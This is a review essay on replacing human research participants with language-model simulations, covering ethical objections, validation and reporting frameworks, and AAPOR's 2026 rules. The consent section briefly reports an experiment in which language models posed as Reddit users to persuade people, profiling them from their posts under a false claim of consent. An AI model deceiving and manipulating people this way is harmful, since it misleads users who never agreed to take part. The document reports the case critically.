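The corrected figure of 52 percent describes the town as a whole and does not show which residents would take the bus. Subtracting 10 points from every prediction leaves the correlation with individuals' answers unchanged, so a digital twin that misrepresents someone still does so after calibration. A researcher also cannot subtract an average error from a written comment, so an accurate overall percentage does not make the comments of a persona with impaired vision more faithful to what blind people say.

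Calibration also depends on who is in the human sample. If the survey misses residents who have no internet access or don't speak its language, the correction for them comes from other people's answers. Greater precision can also lead researchers to survey fewer people. If simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.7, a city could survey 500 residents instead of 980 and report the same margin of error. But 480 fewer residents would have a chance to answer, and some objections to leaving them out don't depend on the estimate's accuracy.

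## Ethical objections to replacing people, and the replies

If a model could predict exactly how every resident would answer, the city would no longer misreport anyone's opinion, and objections about accuracy would disappear. But residents would still have no chance to refuse, criticize the question or raise something the city hadn't considered, so objections about who gets to take part would remain.

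### Representation, inclusion and understanding

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals to use language models in place of human participants in opinion surveys, psychology, product design and the labeling of data for AI systems. Thirteen were papers or reports and three were commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a reason, eight mentioned lower costs, eight more diverse data, and six protecting participants from harm. The team judged ten to be in favor of substitution, five mixed and one critical. The team started with proposals that had attracted attention and followed their citations, so these counts describe prominent examples rather than the whole field.

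The review identifies four practical obstacles. Models invent false information, reproduce minority opinions poorly and miss changes in attitudes after their training ends, and text cannot replace measurements such as reaction time or pupil dilation. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome all four. They concede that none defeats the argument that using models protects participants, since a researcher might accept some inaccuracy to spare people harm.

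"The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion" mainly argues that substitution conflicts with representation, inclusion and understanding, however good the model is. The paper takes the first two values from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on citizen participation in planning. Representation means that a project reflects and responds to the participants' interests, and inclusion means that participants have some power over it. People can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report misconduct to a regulator or a journalist. When a model replaces them, some of these powers pass to its developers and the rest are lost.

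A model that followed public opinion closely would address part of the complaint about representation, but it would not give anyone more power. But many ordinary surveys also fail Arnstein's test. Someone who answers a telephone poll has no say over the questions or how the results are used, so being replaced by a model mainly takes away their right to refuse. Residents who would have helped to plan the bus route lose much more. The argument about inclusion is therefore much stronger for participatory research than for polls.

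Agnew and colleagues explain what they mean by understanding with an imagined study in which people see two website designs and rate which they prefer on a scale from 1 to 7. The researcher can interpret a 2 as a preference for the first design by imagining being in the participant's place. If an alien nudged the mouse and registered a 2, the researcher would have no reason to think that it preferred either design. Language models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues doubt that researchers can put themselves in a model's place to any great extent.

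This matters more for explanation than for prediction. If the alien's clicks had matched people's choices across hundreds of designs, a company could reasonably use them to guess which design would be popular, but a psychologist would learn little about why people preferred it. Agnew and colleagues suggest that if models prefer the first option on a list, a researcher might cautiously infer that consumers are swayed by order too. But Dominguez-Olmedo found that models may choose an option just because it is labeled A.

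### What interviewers missed in a simulated participant

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers in the United States to interview GPT-4 Turbo. Each brought a transcript from one of their own studies, wrote a persona for the model and questioned it for 30 to 45 minutes. Many were impressed at first. One, who had studied older adults, found that the complaints the model generated about having no control over daily routines in care homes closely matched what people had told him.

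The differences emerged as the conversations went on. When the model played a low-income Latina student going to an elite university, it dwelt on what her community lacked, but when it played just a student admitted to such a university, it described a supportive family and ample resources. Its answers were long but included few concrete events, and it rarely disagreed with the interviewer. Real participants had been less predictable. One researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers little information, until some drivers told her they had all they needed. Another said that occupational therapists described best practice at first and admitted only on the fourth day that they often separated people with dementia from other residents.

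Better models and fuller personas might correct many of these faults. The study used one model from 2024, and most of the interviewers were skeptical before they started, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do. It is better evidence of what interviewers get from human participants besides answers. One researcher recalled a gig worker who clearly knew more about a sensitive subject than he wanted to say. A model would probably have kept talking, and the researcher would not have learned that people avoid the subject. Other participants came because they wanted someone to hear their complaints. A researcher who works with deaf people feared that simulating them would damage the trust of a community already wary of misrepresentation.

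Kapania and colleagues connect these losses to what Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora call the surrogate effect, in which a technology seems to take over people's work while hiding the labor that makes it possible. A simulated participant displaces members of a community but may depend on what they wrote online and on the work of poorly paid data labelers. The people who wrote those posts never agreed to take part in research. Workers who discussed on Reddit how to resist an employer, for example, might not want a simulated interview to reveal their tactics.

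A perfect model would not solve this problem of consent. But the same objection applies to any use of a model trained on such text, including correcting a paper's grammar. In simulations, researchers also present the writers' experiences as data about a community, without the permission they would need to interview its members.

### Objections from social scientists

Researchers often simulate participants because human data are scarce. In *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024) reply that data may be scarce because people refused to take part, or because nobody thought they were worth asking. If few undocumented migrants answer a survey because they fear the authorities, simulated migrants would fill the gap in the data and make the fear easier to overlook.

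Rossi and colleagues also question what kind of knowledge a simulation provides. They draw on Donna Haraway's idea of situated knowledge, which holds that what people know depends on their position in the world. Readers of a survey can ask who answered, where and when, but it is much harder to say whose position a model's answer reflects. Checking the model against famous experiments may not help, because it may have learned what Western readers believe about those experiments. A simulation that produced a new finding would also fail this check, because passing requires agreement with old findings.

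In *I strongly feel that this is an insult to life itself*, a blog post from the early months of ChatGPT, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that a science of human beings defeats its own purpose if it removes them. He blames the pressure to publish. By his count, a 2012 article that tested a cheap online source of survey participants had about 4,600 citations, often from researchers who treated it as permission to use that source. He feared that researchers would cite Argyle and colleagues' study in the same way.

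Munger thinks models can imitate people in many behavioral experiments because the experiments leave people so little freedom. In one economic game, participants can only accept or reject an offer. This criticism applies even when the participants are human. If Munger is right, less is lost by replacing the participants in such a game than by replacing people in an interview, but it would be better to design experiments in which people can do more.

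Molly Crockett and Lisa Messeri warn that AI can create "illusions of understanding", in which output looks so insightful that users overestimate what they have learned. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, applies the warning to GPT-4's successful predictions of survey experiments, which he considers useful forecasts but no substitute for understanding. Accuracy could make the problem worse, because a charity that can reliably predict which appeal will raise more money might see less reason to find out why. According to Agnew and colleagues, Crockett and Messeri have also argued that models' training text reinforces psychology's existing focus on WEIRD populations. More varied text could reduce that problem.

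### The defense of simulation

In 2023, Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues saw in language models a chance to test theories of human behavior at great scale and speed. The same year, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues made a more limited case for psychology in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* Because models had made human-like judgments in several areas, the team asked when models might replace people, and concluded that they might be most useful for particular topics, tasks, samples and stages of research. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable to moral psychology in several ways.

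One difficulty with the limited case is knowing where its limits are. Suppose a model rates an action as wrong when researchers expected most people to accept it. The rating may reflect a moral view that people really hold or an irrelevant detail in the prompt, and researchers can tell which only by collecting human answers.

Jacy Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They identify five problems with current simulations and argue that researchers can make progress on all of them.

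| Problem | Example | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Models give nearly identical answers in a game where people's answers vary widely | Add detail about each person, such as an interview |
| Bias | A model that avoids stereotypes may simulate as many female chief executives as male ones | Reduce the biases that make the simulation less accurate |
| Sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please | Models trust other players more than people do | Ask for an expert's prediction instead of a performance |
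| Alienness, or human-like answers from unhuman processes | Simulated personality traits are too strongly connected | Study the processes inside the model |
| Generalization | Predictions for unusual toothpaste flavors are poor | Test models on data collected after their training |

In the game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, while the median choice among people was 17. A fair assistant and an accurate simulator may need different training. For example, about 90 percent of top executives at the largest American companies are men, so a simulation with equal numbers of men and women would be wrong. Most American pharmacists are now women, so a simulation that made them mostly men would be both stereotyped and inaccurate.

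There is some evidence that models can generalize. GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, yet when researchers had the model simulate American liberals and conservatives, the simulated groups took the same sides on masks and vaccine mandates that real ones took during the pandemic. But in the 2026 tests, simulated groups were still too uniform and too far apart, so the claim that researchers can solve all five problems remains a prediction. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, suggests that optimists test models on more complex patterns of behavior, and that skeptics compare how models and human minds work internally.

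Anthis and colleagues believe the two sides agree about the ethics more than they seem to. They note that most critics object to inaccuracy, and that the remaining arguments tend to oppose relying entirely on technology, which they have not seen anyone in the research literature propose. However, Kapania and colleagues quote a company that offered user research "without the users". Anthis and colleagues also foresee complete simulated studies when research with people would be possible but impractical. The people left out of such a study lose their say in it even if other researchers continue to interview people.

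### Sparing people harm, saving money and avoiding flawed samples

Simulation could spare people distressing research. Aher and colleagues suggested using it to study what to say to someone who is suicidal. Asking people to describe discrimination or violence can also make them relive it. But if the model answers wrongly, the results may harm patients whose treatment relies on them. In Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, Matt Hodgkinson, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, calls this use "incredibly risky". The argument for sparing people distress is more convincing when researchers use simulation to discard bad ideas and then test the remaining ones carefully with people. One of Kapania's interviewees also saw a use for simulating members of hate groups, whom she would not feel safe interviewing, to develop defenses against them online.

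Lower costs could also make research fairer. Anthis and colleagues point out that expensive studies exclude researchers with little money, especially in poorer countries. Agnew and colleagues agree that cheap simulations would be particularly helpful outside corporate laboratories. But models match people in poorer and less Western countries worst, so simulations would save the most money where their data are least reliable.

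Human samples have their own biases. Some people refuse to answer, others say what they think is acceptable, and psychologists have studied WEIRD populations far more than the rest of the world. Igor Grossmann told Axios, in *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), that questions about representative samples arise in any social science study. Some supposedly human data may also come from language models. Scientific American describes a study estimating that 33 to 46 percent of workers on a crowdsourcing site had used a language model to complete a task.

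These flaws are a good reason not to treat human answers as perfect, but they do not make simulated answers better. A model learns from people who also leave things out and try to look good, and its training adds more errors. *Synthetic social data* concludes that even a small, skewed sample of real people may be more reliable than synthetic data. In Kim and Cho's study, a corrected simulation did better than a very small human sample used alone, but the correction needed that sample.

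### How the objections apply to each use

Most of the critics accept some use of language models before a study begins. Munger approves of trying out experiments on them, Rossi and colleagues accept them for prototypes and first tests of a hypothesis, and many of Kapania's interviewees thought the models could help test interview questions. The objections become stronger as researchers use simulated answers closer to the final result.

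| Objection | Pretesting | Filling gaps | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers may be wrong | Weak, because people answer the final version | Strong for small groups, where the model may supply most of the data | Strong, because the answers are the result |
| People lose their say | Moderate, because pilot participants can challenge a question | Strong if someone chose not to answer | Strong, most of all in participatory research |
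| Researchers lose understanding | Weak if interviews with people follow | Moderate | Strong for explanations, weaker for forecasts |
| Writers did not consent to the use of their text | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Pretesting on a model also raises ethical problems. If the researcher in the driver study had piloted her questions only on a model, she might have kept her mistaken assumption about the apps. One of Kapania's interviewees warned that a simulated pilot could lead a project to focus on subjects that real participants would never have raised. Researchers can safely use a model to check a questionnaire for broken routing, but not to find out whether a community considers the whole questionnaire misguided.

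Whether it is ethical to estimate a missing answer depends on why it is missing. Estimating an answer that a computer fault deleted does not override anyone's wishes, but estimating one that a respondent skipped, such as their immigration status, supplies what that person chose to withhold. Conventional statistics raises the same issue, so the method matters less than how the researcher uses the estimate. The estimate does little harm as part of a national total but could do great harm if attached to the individual's record.

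How serious it is to replace people with models depends on the purpose of the study. When a company simulates customers to choose between two toothpaste flavors, the customers lose little by not being asked, and the company suffers most from a mistake. When a council simulates disabled residents to plan its buses, it makes a decision about people who had no chance to object, and those residents suffer from a mistake, especially if flattening hides their needs.

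### Consent and digital twins

A digital twin imitates a particular person, unlike a persona built only from an age, a region and a political party, so it raises the question of what that person agreed to. The Belmont Report, a 1978 statement of American research ethics, sets three conditions for informed consent. As Trott explains in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, participants must receive the relevant information, be able to understand it and be free from unjustified pressure to take part.

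The first condition is hard to meet with twins, because researchers cannot tell people about questions that nobody has written yet. Someone who lets researchers compare a twin's answers with their own agrees to a limited use, and they see the questions because they have to answer them too. When the researchers, or others who obtain the data, put new questions to the twin, the use is no longer limited and the person no longer sees the questions. Toubia's team published its participants' answers, so anyone can build twins from them and ask about subjects the participants never discussed.

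Researchers often reanalyze old surveys for purposes the respondents did not foresee, and defenders could say that questioning a twin is no different. The comparison is fair when the researcher reports only averages and nobody can identify the individuals. But unlike reanalysis, a twin produces answers that people never gave. Suppose a woman talks to an interviewer for two hours about her work, family and church but never mentions abortion. If a researcher then asks her twin about abortion, a wrong answer attributes to her a view she does not hold, and a right one may reveal a view she preferred to keep private.

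Better models would make digital twins less likely to misrepresent people but more likely to expose them. Twins as inaccurate as those in Peng and colleagues' studies are more likely to misrepresent people than to expose them. Consent would matter more for a very accurate twin, because questioning it would be nearly the same as questioning the person without letting them decline to answer.

Building a twin may also involve other people's data. To make twins more accurate, Anthis and colleagues suggest adding participants' emails, messages and social media posts, and perhaps text written by their friends, relatives or coworkers. Even if a participant agrees to share an inbox, it contains messages from people who have not agreed to share them.

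Researchers can use public posts to profile people who do not know that a study exists. Trott describes an experiment, attributed to researchers at the University of Zurich, in which language models posed as users of a Reddit forum and tried to change other users' minds. In one prompt, the researchers asked a model to infer people's characteristics from their posting histories and falsely stated that these people had given informed consent. The researchers used the profiles to tailor arguments, not to simulate survey answers, but the same technique could supply the data for a twin.

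Consent can also become out of date. Anthis and colleagues propose keeping old interviews current by giving the model recent news articles. The twin would react to events that the person never discussed with the researchers, and the person might have changed their mind since the interview. The researchers could find out only by contacting the person again, and then they could ask the new questions directly.

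## Guidelines scholars have proposed for individual studies

Several scholars have responded to these objections by proposing procedures for planning, testing and reporting a simulated study. The procedures are voluntary and supplement any binding code that applies to the research.

### Six fallacies and their safeguards

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2024) makes the broadest critique in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, identifying six fallacies behind the idea that models can replace participants.

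| Fallacy | The mistake | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Token prediction as human intelligence | Taking generated text for someone's opinion | Treat it as a product of the training text and the prompt |
| Average human | Assuming the model answers as a typical person would | Compare its answers with those of the group under study |
| Alignment as explanation | Assuming that matching answers come from matching mental processes | Check that relevant changes to the task alter the answers and irrelevant ones do not |
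| Anthropomorphism | Writing that a model "believes" or "feels" something | Describe what the model produced and under what conditions |
| Identity essentialization | Letting a label such as "Black woman" stand for a whole person | Add context to the persona and look for assumptions in the prompt |
| Substitution | Using simulated answers as the main evidence about people | Confirm the result with human data |

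The third fallacy, and the easiest to commit after a successful test, is to assume that a model reached its answers the same way people did because the answers match. A digital clock and a mechanical one show the same time by different means. Lin cites a test of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief. Models did as well as people on the standard version but did poorly after small changes to the story.

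The safeguard against essentialization is weaker than the others. Lin suggests replacing "a Black woman" with a description such as a young entrepreneur in Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion. But Lin concedes that the details a researcher chooses may reflect the researcher's own idea of what matters to the person, and only people from the group can correct that.

Lin's published version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, separates technical limits, which engineering could remove, from conceptual ones, which it could not. Better training text might make a model's answers more typical of a group, but even perfect agreement with people's answers would not explain why they answer as they do. Lin also argues that no efficient algorithm could behave like a human in all circumstances. This is a weak objection to an ordinary survey simulation,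 which only has to match people on a few dozen questions. The substitution fallacy is a bigger practical problem, because collecting human data to check the simulation removes much of the saving.

### Lin's procedure for a simulated study

Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, gives more practical instructions. In the order of a typical study, the main steps are:

1. Decide whether simulation suits the question and the population. Lin accepts it for early exploration when participants are hard to recruit, provided that members of the community later confirm the findings.
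2. Audit whether the model can credibly represent the group. Look for stereotyped answers, check how much the answers vary, and compare them with recent data from the community.
3. Involve community members in the design and validation. If the group is marginalized or vulnerable, its members should help write the prompts, interpret the answers and set limits on their use.
4. Vary the model, settings and wording, and include questions that were not in the training text.
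5. Record when the training text ends. If opinion on the topic changes quickly, collect current human answers.
6. Report the model version, prompts, settings, checks and limitations, and label simulated findings clearly.

The check on variation can reveal serious failures. Lin describes a test that ran GPT-3.5 through 14 psychology studies. In six of them, the model gave nearly identical answers every time. The published version of *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* also makes open-weight models the default, so that other teams can repeat the work.

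University ethics boards usually protect the individuals who take part in a study, but a simulation may have no participants. Lin wants boards to ask whether simulation is appropriate for the question and population, what human validation it needs, how the researchers will avoid misleading readers, and whether the results could harm the group being simulated. Lin also argues that speed and low cost don't justify bypassing the people a study is about.

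### Matching the evidence to the claim

People often say they will do something and then don't, so even a model that reproduces their survey answers perfectly may predict their behavior badly. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) therefore want researchers to state exactly which kind of agreement between model and people they have shown.

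| Level | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| C: behavior | Predictions and what people in the group actually did |
| L0: location | Averages or shares |
| L1: dispersion | How widely answers vary |
| L2: response process | Reactions to the wording, order and format of questions |
| L3: structure | Relationships among answers |
| E: experiments | The direction and approximate size of treatment effects |

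The evidence a study needs depends on its use:

- For exploration, such as piloting a questionnaire, the simulation should pass L0 to L2 in every relevant group. The researchers must disclose any group for which they have no human comparison.
- To stand in for a human sample, it must also pass L3 and E, and the researchers need some human answers for calibration.
- To forecast behavior or divide resources between groups, it must pass C in each group. Its predictions should be at least as good as the group's known rate of the behavior and the same model's predictions without a persona.

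A simulation can fail by being too consistent. When people rate their satisfaction with life in general and then with one part of it, the two ratings correlate at about 0.32, but the correlation rises to about 0.67 when the order is reversed. Simulated personas whose answers didn't change with the order would hide an effect that a survey designer needs to know about.

Kutzner and colleagues also want researchers to choose the groups before they see any simulated results, based on the decision at stake. For a tariff that rewards drivers for charging electric cars at certain hours, access to a private charger probably matters more than age. They say the report should give the result for the worst group as well as the average, and should show groups with no data instead of dropping them. It should also describe how the team built the personas, including the text given to the model, the number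 of answers per persona, and the source and legal basis of any personal data. A persona may represent an identifiable person only with that person's consent.

Kutzner and colleagues link these duties to three kinds of justice. They assess distributional justice by how errors are spread across groups, recognition by the variety of answers preserved within each group, and procedural justice by documentation. Documentation leaves out much of procedural justice, which normally concerns who takes part in a decision. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders criticize a study but gives them no part in it. The team accepts that good scores on all three would not prove that a use is fair.

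Few simulations could meet the standard for forecasting. The team knew of no studies that had tested synthetic samples against behavior outside laboratory tasks and economic games. In a rare exception, Verasight compared a simulation with the 2026 Senate results, and the simulation did worse than the polls.

The rule for exploration may be too strict. The simulation that usefully ranked 22 possible survey questions would have failed L0, because it greatly overstated how often people walk. Artificial Societies, which sells simulated audiences, funded three of the researchers, and the other four founded it or work for it. Their standards are still demanding for such companies.

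### When a political party may simulate a focus group

In a focus group, a moderator leads a few people in a discussion so that researchers can observe how they react to ideas and to each other. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for parties that want to simulate a focus group.

The party first decides what the focus group is for. If it wants to learn how voters form and defend their views in conversation, it needs real people, even when the stakes are low. It may still use AI to help write the discussion guide or analyze the transcript. If the party only wants to compare messages or test a strategy, the rules depend on what would happen if the result were wrong.

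| Use of the result | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Prompted personas, with or without voter data |
| Limited, reversible choices, such as scheduling | Personas built from voter data, or a simulation that people have helped to calibrate |
| Paid advertising or voter targeting | A simulation calibrated with people, then live groups or experiments before launch |

Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented campaign with three messages. Simulated swing voters favor message A but doubt its credibility. The party then holds three live groups, whose members have different doubts about A and react most strongly to B. It chooses B, simulates an opponent's attacks on it, rewrites the weak points and tests the new version on another live group. In the example, personas built from voter data are not enough for the first decision about which messages to fund,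 although the general rules seem to allow them for such choices.

A party may be tempted to rerun a simulation until it supports one faction, so the people who commission it should not interpret it. Someone inside the party should also be able to demand another simulation or a live group. High-stakes uses need an outside audit. Internal reports must label simulated results, and the party must never present them as public opinion. If AI takes part in a discussion with real people, those people should know beforehand.

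Proposed guidelines forbid three uses even if the simulation is accurate: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, refining messages meant to discourage a group from voting, and using simulated groups to improve disinformation.

Novelli and colleagues also worry that campaign staff who rely on simulations will lose the skill of interpreting real conversations. In the interview *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley raises a risk that these rules do not cover. If politicians use AI to learn what the public thinks and then repeat the results to the public, they may help create the opinion they claim to report.

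### Replacing people only in the pilot

Medina and Mohan (2025) propose a simpler rule in *Artificial research participants in behavioral science*, a review of 26 sources. They would let artificial participants replace people in pilot tests, but only complement them in data collection for the study itself. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar approach, simulate-then-validate, in which researchers use simulations to find faults in a design and choose which hypotheses to test on people.

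The rule is easy to follow, but replacing everyone in the pilot with language models takes away participants' chance to challenge the questions and conflicts with Lin's advice to involve the community while the study is still being designed.

### What a reporting checklist covers

In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) present GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for all research that relies on language models, including simulated surveys. They developed it using the Delphi method, in which experts judge proposals over several rounds. In the first round, 68 experts rated the possible items. In the second, 80 experts voted on a revised list, and an item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to stay.

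The fourteen items that passed cover the model's purpose, how much people supervised it, its exact version and settings, the prompts, personal data, human checks, processing of the output, shared code and financial interests. *GUIDE-LLM* also instructs researchers to describe how they revised their prompts and whether they did so after seeing results. This partly addresses the problem of a researcher trying 50 prompts and publishing one, but it depends on the researcher's honesty.

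In Feuerriegel and colleagues' checklist, assessing possible bias and discussing ethics are optional because neither item won two-thirds support. Comparisons with other models and checks for test material in the training text are also optional. A team could therefore complete every required item for a simulation that badly misrepresents a minority without mentioning that minority. Researchers can also answer "no" to the item on human validation. The checklist is intended to make methods visible, not to prescribe them, so completing it does not show that a study is good.

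Researchers had begun using it by March 2026. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes a completed copy, although the study used models to talk with and coach real participants, not to replace them.

Two other checklists relate more closely to simulation. Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes a checklist and a preregistration template. Kutzner and colleagues' 12-item checklist includes results for each group, variation within each group, and whether the people who ran the tests were independent. For a synthetic survey, it covers much of what GUIDE-LLM leaves optional.

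### Where the frameworks agree and conflict

| | Is substitution allowed? | Who must be consulted? | What must be tested? | What must be disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | No | Members of the simulated community | Stereotypes, variation, wording, and agreement with current human data | Model, prompts, settings, checks and limitations |
| Kutzner and colleagues | Yes, after tests in each group | Nobody in particular | The levels required for the intended use | Persona construction, level claimed, group results and funding |
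| Novelli and colleagues | Only for limited message testing | Real voters, increasingly as stakes rise | Important messages, on people | Which results are simulated, and any AI taking part in a group |
| Feuerriegel and colleagues | No position | Nobody in particular | Nothing, but researchers report any human checks | Fourteen items |

These proposals differ on when models may replace human participants, but none endorses publishing conclusions about a population from a simulation that nobody has compared with people. Kutzner and colleagues permit replacement only with a human benchmark for each group and human answers for calibration. Medina and Mohan let models replace people completely, but only in a pilot, which produces no findings about the public.

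The frameworks differ more over whether researchers must consult the group being simulated. Under Kutzner and colleagues' rules, a simulation could pass every test without anyone in the group knowing about it. Lin would still require researchers to involve the group, which fits the value Agnew and colleagues place on participants' power over research.

### A simulated study of deaf patients

Suppose a health authority wants to know how deaf people who use sign language experience hospital appointments, but its last patient survey reached only 30 of them. A research team proposes to simulate 1,000 more with a language model, since some scholars see models as a way to get data on small minorities.

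The team starts with Lin's audit. Sign languages have no widely used written form, so much of what deaf signers tell each other never becomes training text, and the model may rely heavily on what hearing people write about them. Deaf patients should therefore help write the prompts and judge the answers. The team should also test combinations of identities. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compared 193 people's answers about stereotypes of 50 such combinations with answers from five open models and found systematic mismatches. Lin doubts that text can convey pain or trauma at all. If Lin is right, some of the most important questions would be unsuitable for simulation.

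Next, the team has to decide what to claim. Kutzner and colleagues accept people's own reports as the right target for a study of experience, so the team does not need behavioral data, but it does need a human benchmark. If 15 of the 30 patients say they left an appointment without understanding what the doctor told them, the 95 percent margin of error is about 18 points either way, so simulated figures of 35 percent and 65 percent would both be compatible with the survey. Kutzner and colleagues warn that 30 respondents are too few to support a strong claim that a simulation is right or wrong for a group.

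Scholars recommend using scarce human data for calibration before fine-tuning. In one set of tests they cite, uncorrected simulations had a bias of 24 to 86 percent, and correcting them with a small human sample reduced it to below 5 percent. But with only 30 patients, the correction may add more noise than information unless the model predicts individual patients fairly well. Researchers also cannot meaningfully test measurement invariance on so few patients, so they cannot substitute simulated patients for real ones.

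To find out whether a video interpreting service would reduce missed appointments, the authority needs attendance records. Kutzner and colleagues expect simulations to overestimate the use of new services, because models are poor at imitating people who do not know that a service exists or cannot work out how to book it.

The first question Novelli and colleagues posed for parties also applies here. A study of how deaf patients make sense of their treatment requires talking with deaf patients. The authority could use a simulation to shorten a list of possible appointment letters, then show the best ones to patients. Under Medina and Mohan's rule, simulated patients could also replace people in a pilot of the questionnaire. This pilot might reveal a confusing instruction but not that a question about "calling the clinic" assumes the patient can use a telephone.

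Together, the frameworks suggest a study in which signing interviewers talk to deaf patients and the model helps prepare the questions. The researchers would report the GUIDE-LLM items and explain why they included no simulated findings about the patients' experience.

The team would still have to settle several matters that the frameworks leave open. Lin does not specify how many deaf people to consult, or what should happen if they disagree about whether the model represents them. Kutzner and colleagues tell researchers to set an acceptable error in advance but do not say how large it may be, so a lenient team could choose a limit that almost any simulation would meet. They also consider 30 people too few but do not say how many would be enough. Novelli and colleagues leave parties to judge when a decision becomes high-stakes.

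An error of 10 points matters more for some decisions than for others, so a single threshold for all studies would make little sense. The team could derive one from its own decision. If the authority will hire more interpreters when at least 40 percent of deaf patients leave without understanding their doctor, an estimate of 70 percent can be off by 20 points without changing the outcome, but an error of 10 points could change it if the estimate is 45 percent. Under Lin's guide, deaf patients would help set such limits, since they would be harmed if the authority wrongly decided that it had enough interpreters.

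## The rules professional bodies have adopted

A team that simulates deaf patients can set its own limit on error, but it has less freedom in how it describes the results if it belongs to a professional association. In June 2026, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the leading association of American pollsters and survey researchers, amended their code of ethics to cover simulated answers.

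### What AAPOR's code requires

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines participants and respondents as human beings, which excludes digital twins and synthetic respondents. Researchers who include answers from these sources in a study of public opinion must identify the answers as AI-generated. They should not call data created by AI a "poll" or "survey", because those words imply that the data come primarily from people.

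In an April summary of the proposed changes, AAPOR (2026) described this rule as covering AI-generated data "alone". The final code omits that word, which makes mixed studies harder to classify. A study with 2,000 interviews and 100 simulated answers is presumably still a survey. It is less clear what to call the corrected estimate for the bus route, which combined the answers of 500 residents with 10,000 simulated ones. Most of those answers are simulated, but on average the human answers determine the result.

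When researchers release results, either publicly or to a client, they must also:

- state whether the sample came from random selection, from volunteers, from AI or from a combination
- make clear, if the sample is mixed, that not all participants were human
- describe how they generated any AI responses
- give the number of human responses
- list the tasks AI performed, such as generating answers or cleaning data
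- explain at which steps people checked the AI's output, and how
- acknowledge the limitations of the study, including those of any AI tools

The rule for mixed samples is oddly worded, since by the code's own definition every participant is human. It is also unclear whether researchers must publish their persona prompts. They must disclose any instructions given to chatbots, which could include persona prompts, but that clause deals with questionnaires and interview scripts.

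The code's disclosure rules also require researchers to discuss any imputation, the statistical term for estimating missing answers. Participants have a right to skip any question, but the code doesn't settle whether a researcher may then use a model to fill in the answer.

Under these rules, a company may replace everyone in a study with synthetic respondents if it discloses this and doesn't call the result a survey. The code forbids fabrication, so a simulated answer could count as fabricated if the company presented it as a person's. Members also promise to use only methods that suit the research question and not to choose methods they know to be misleading. That could rule out substitution on topics where models have done badly, but members have to judge this themselves, because AAPOR keeps advice on methods out of the code.

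AAPOR used to review the code every five years. It now plans to do so more often because AI is changing survey research quickly.

### How the task force ranks and tests AI

The code shares much of its wording on AI with the report that AAPOR's task force published in May 2026. Rothschild and colleagues rank the jobs AI can do in survey research by risk. Collecting data is the riskiest, followed by analyzing data, reporting results and helping to draft questions. Within data collection, they consider synthetic responses the riskiest core task. They distinguish three uses of these responses and consider pretesting the safest, filling gaps more consequential, and substitution the most dangerous.

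Survey researchers usually classify errors using a framework called total survey error, which covers problems such as missing part of the population or misleading respondents with a badly worded question. Rothschild and colleagues point out that this framework assumes a human respondent, so it largely doesn't apply to a study without people. This is another reason they prefer the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples".

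The task force proposes four criteria for judging any use of AI.

| Criterion | What it asks | Possible check on synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Is the model doing the intended task? | Look for answers that were not on the list, or a 65-year-old woman who reports using birth control |
| Performance | How well does it do the task? | Compare averages and correlations with people's answers |
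| Sensitivity | Do reasonable changes alter the result? | Reword the prompt or switch models |
| Reliability | Does the same set-up keep giving the same result? | Rerun a fixed set of prompts at intervals |

Before using the model, researchers should decide how well it needs to perform, and they should not draw conclusions from its output until it has met the first two criteria. The report sets no universal thresholds. When a study replaces people with a model, the task force considers it ideal to include at least some human respondents for comparison.

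One of the suggested validity checks could let a biased simulation pass. If a model has filled in respondents' political parties, the task force expects a roughly even split overall, with a Democratic lean among women, young people and minorities. A model that made nearly every young woman a Democrat would also produce that lean. Smith and others found that simulations tend to exaggerate differences between groups, so a useful check has to compare both the direction and the size of the lean with human data.

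### What the disclosures leave out

The task force divides its disclosures into two tiers. The required ones closely match the code. The enhanced ones, which the task force urges journals to demand, include the model's version and settings, the dates of use, the prompts, any fine-tuning, the computer code and any known biases. A researcher who buys synthetic responses from a vendor may be unable to find out most of this, and can then report that the details are unknown. Rothschild and colleagues encourage vendors to be more open but place no duties on them.

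Researchers may not have to disclose simulated pretests. The task force wants them to report when AI acts as a respondent, but it also compares a simulated pretest to help from a colleague, which researchers generally don't have to report. It reasons that readers can inspect the finished questionnaire themselves. But readers can't see what is missing from it, such as a topic that human pilot participants would have raised.

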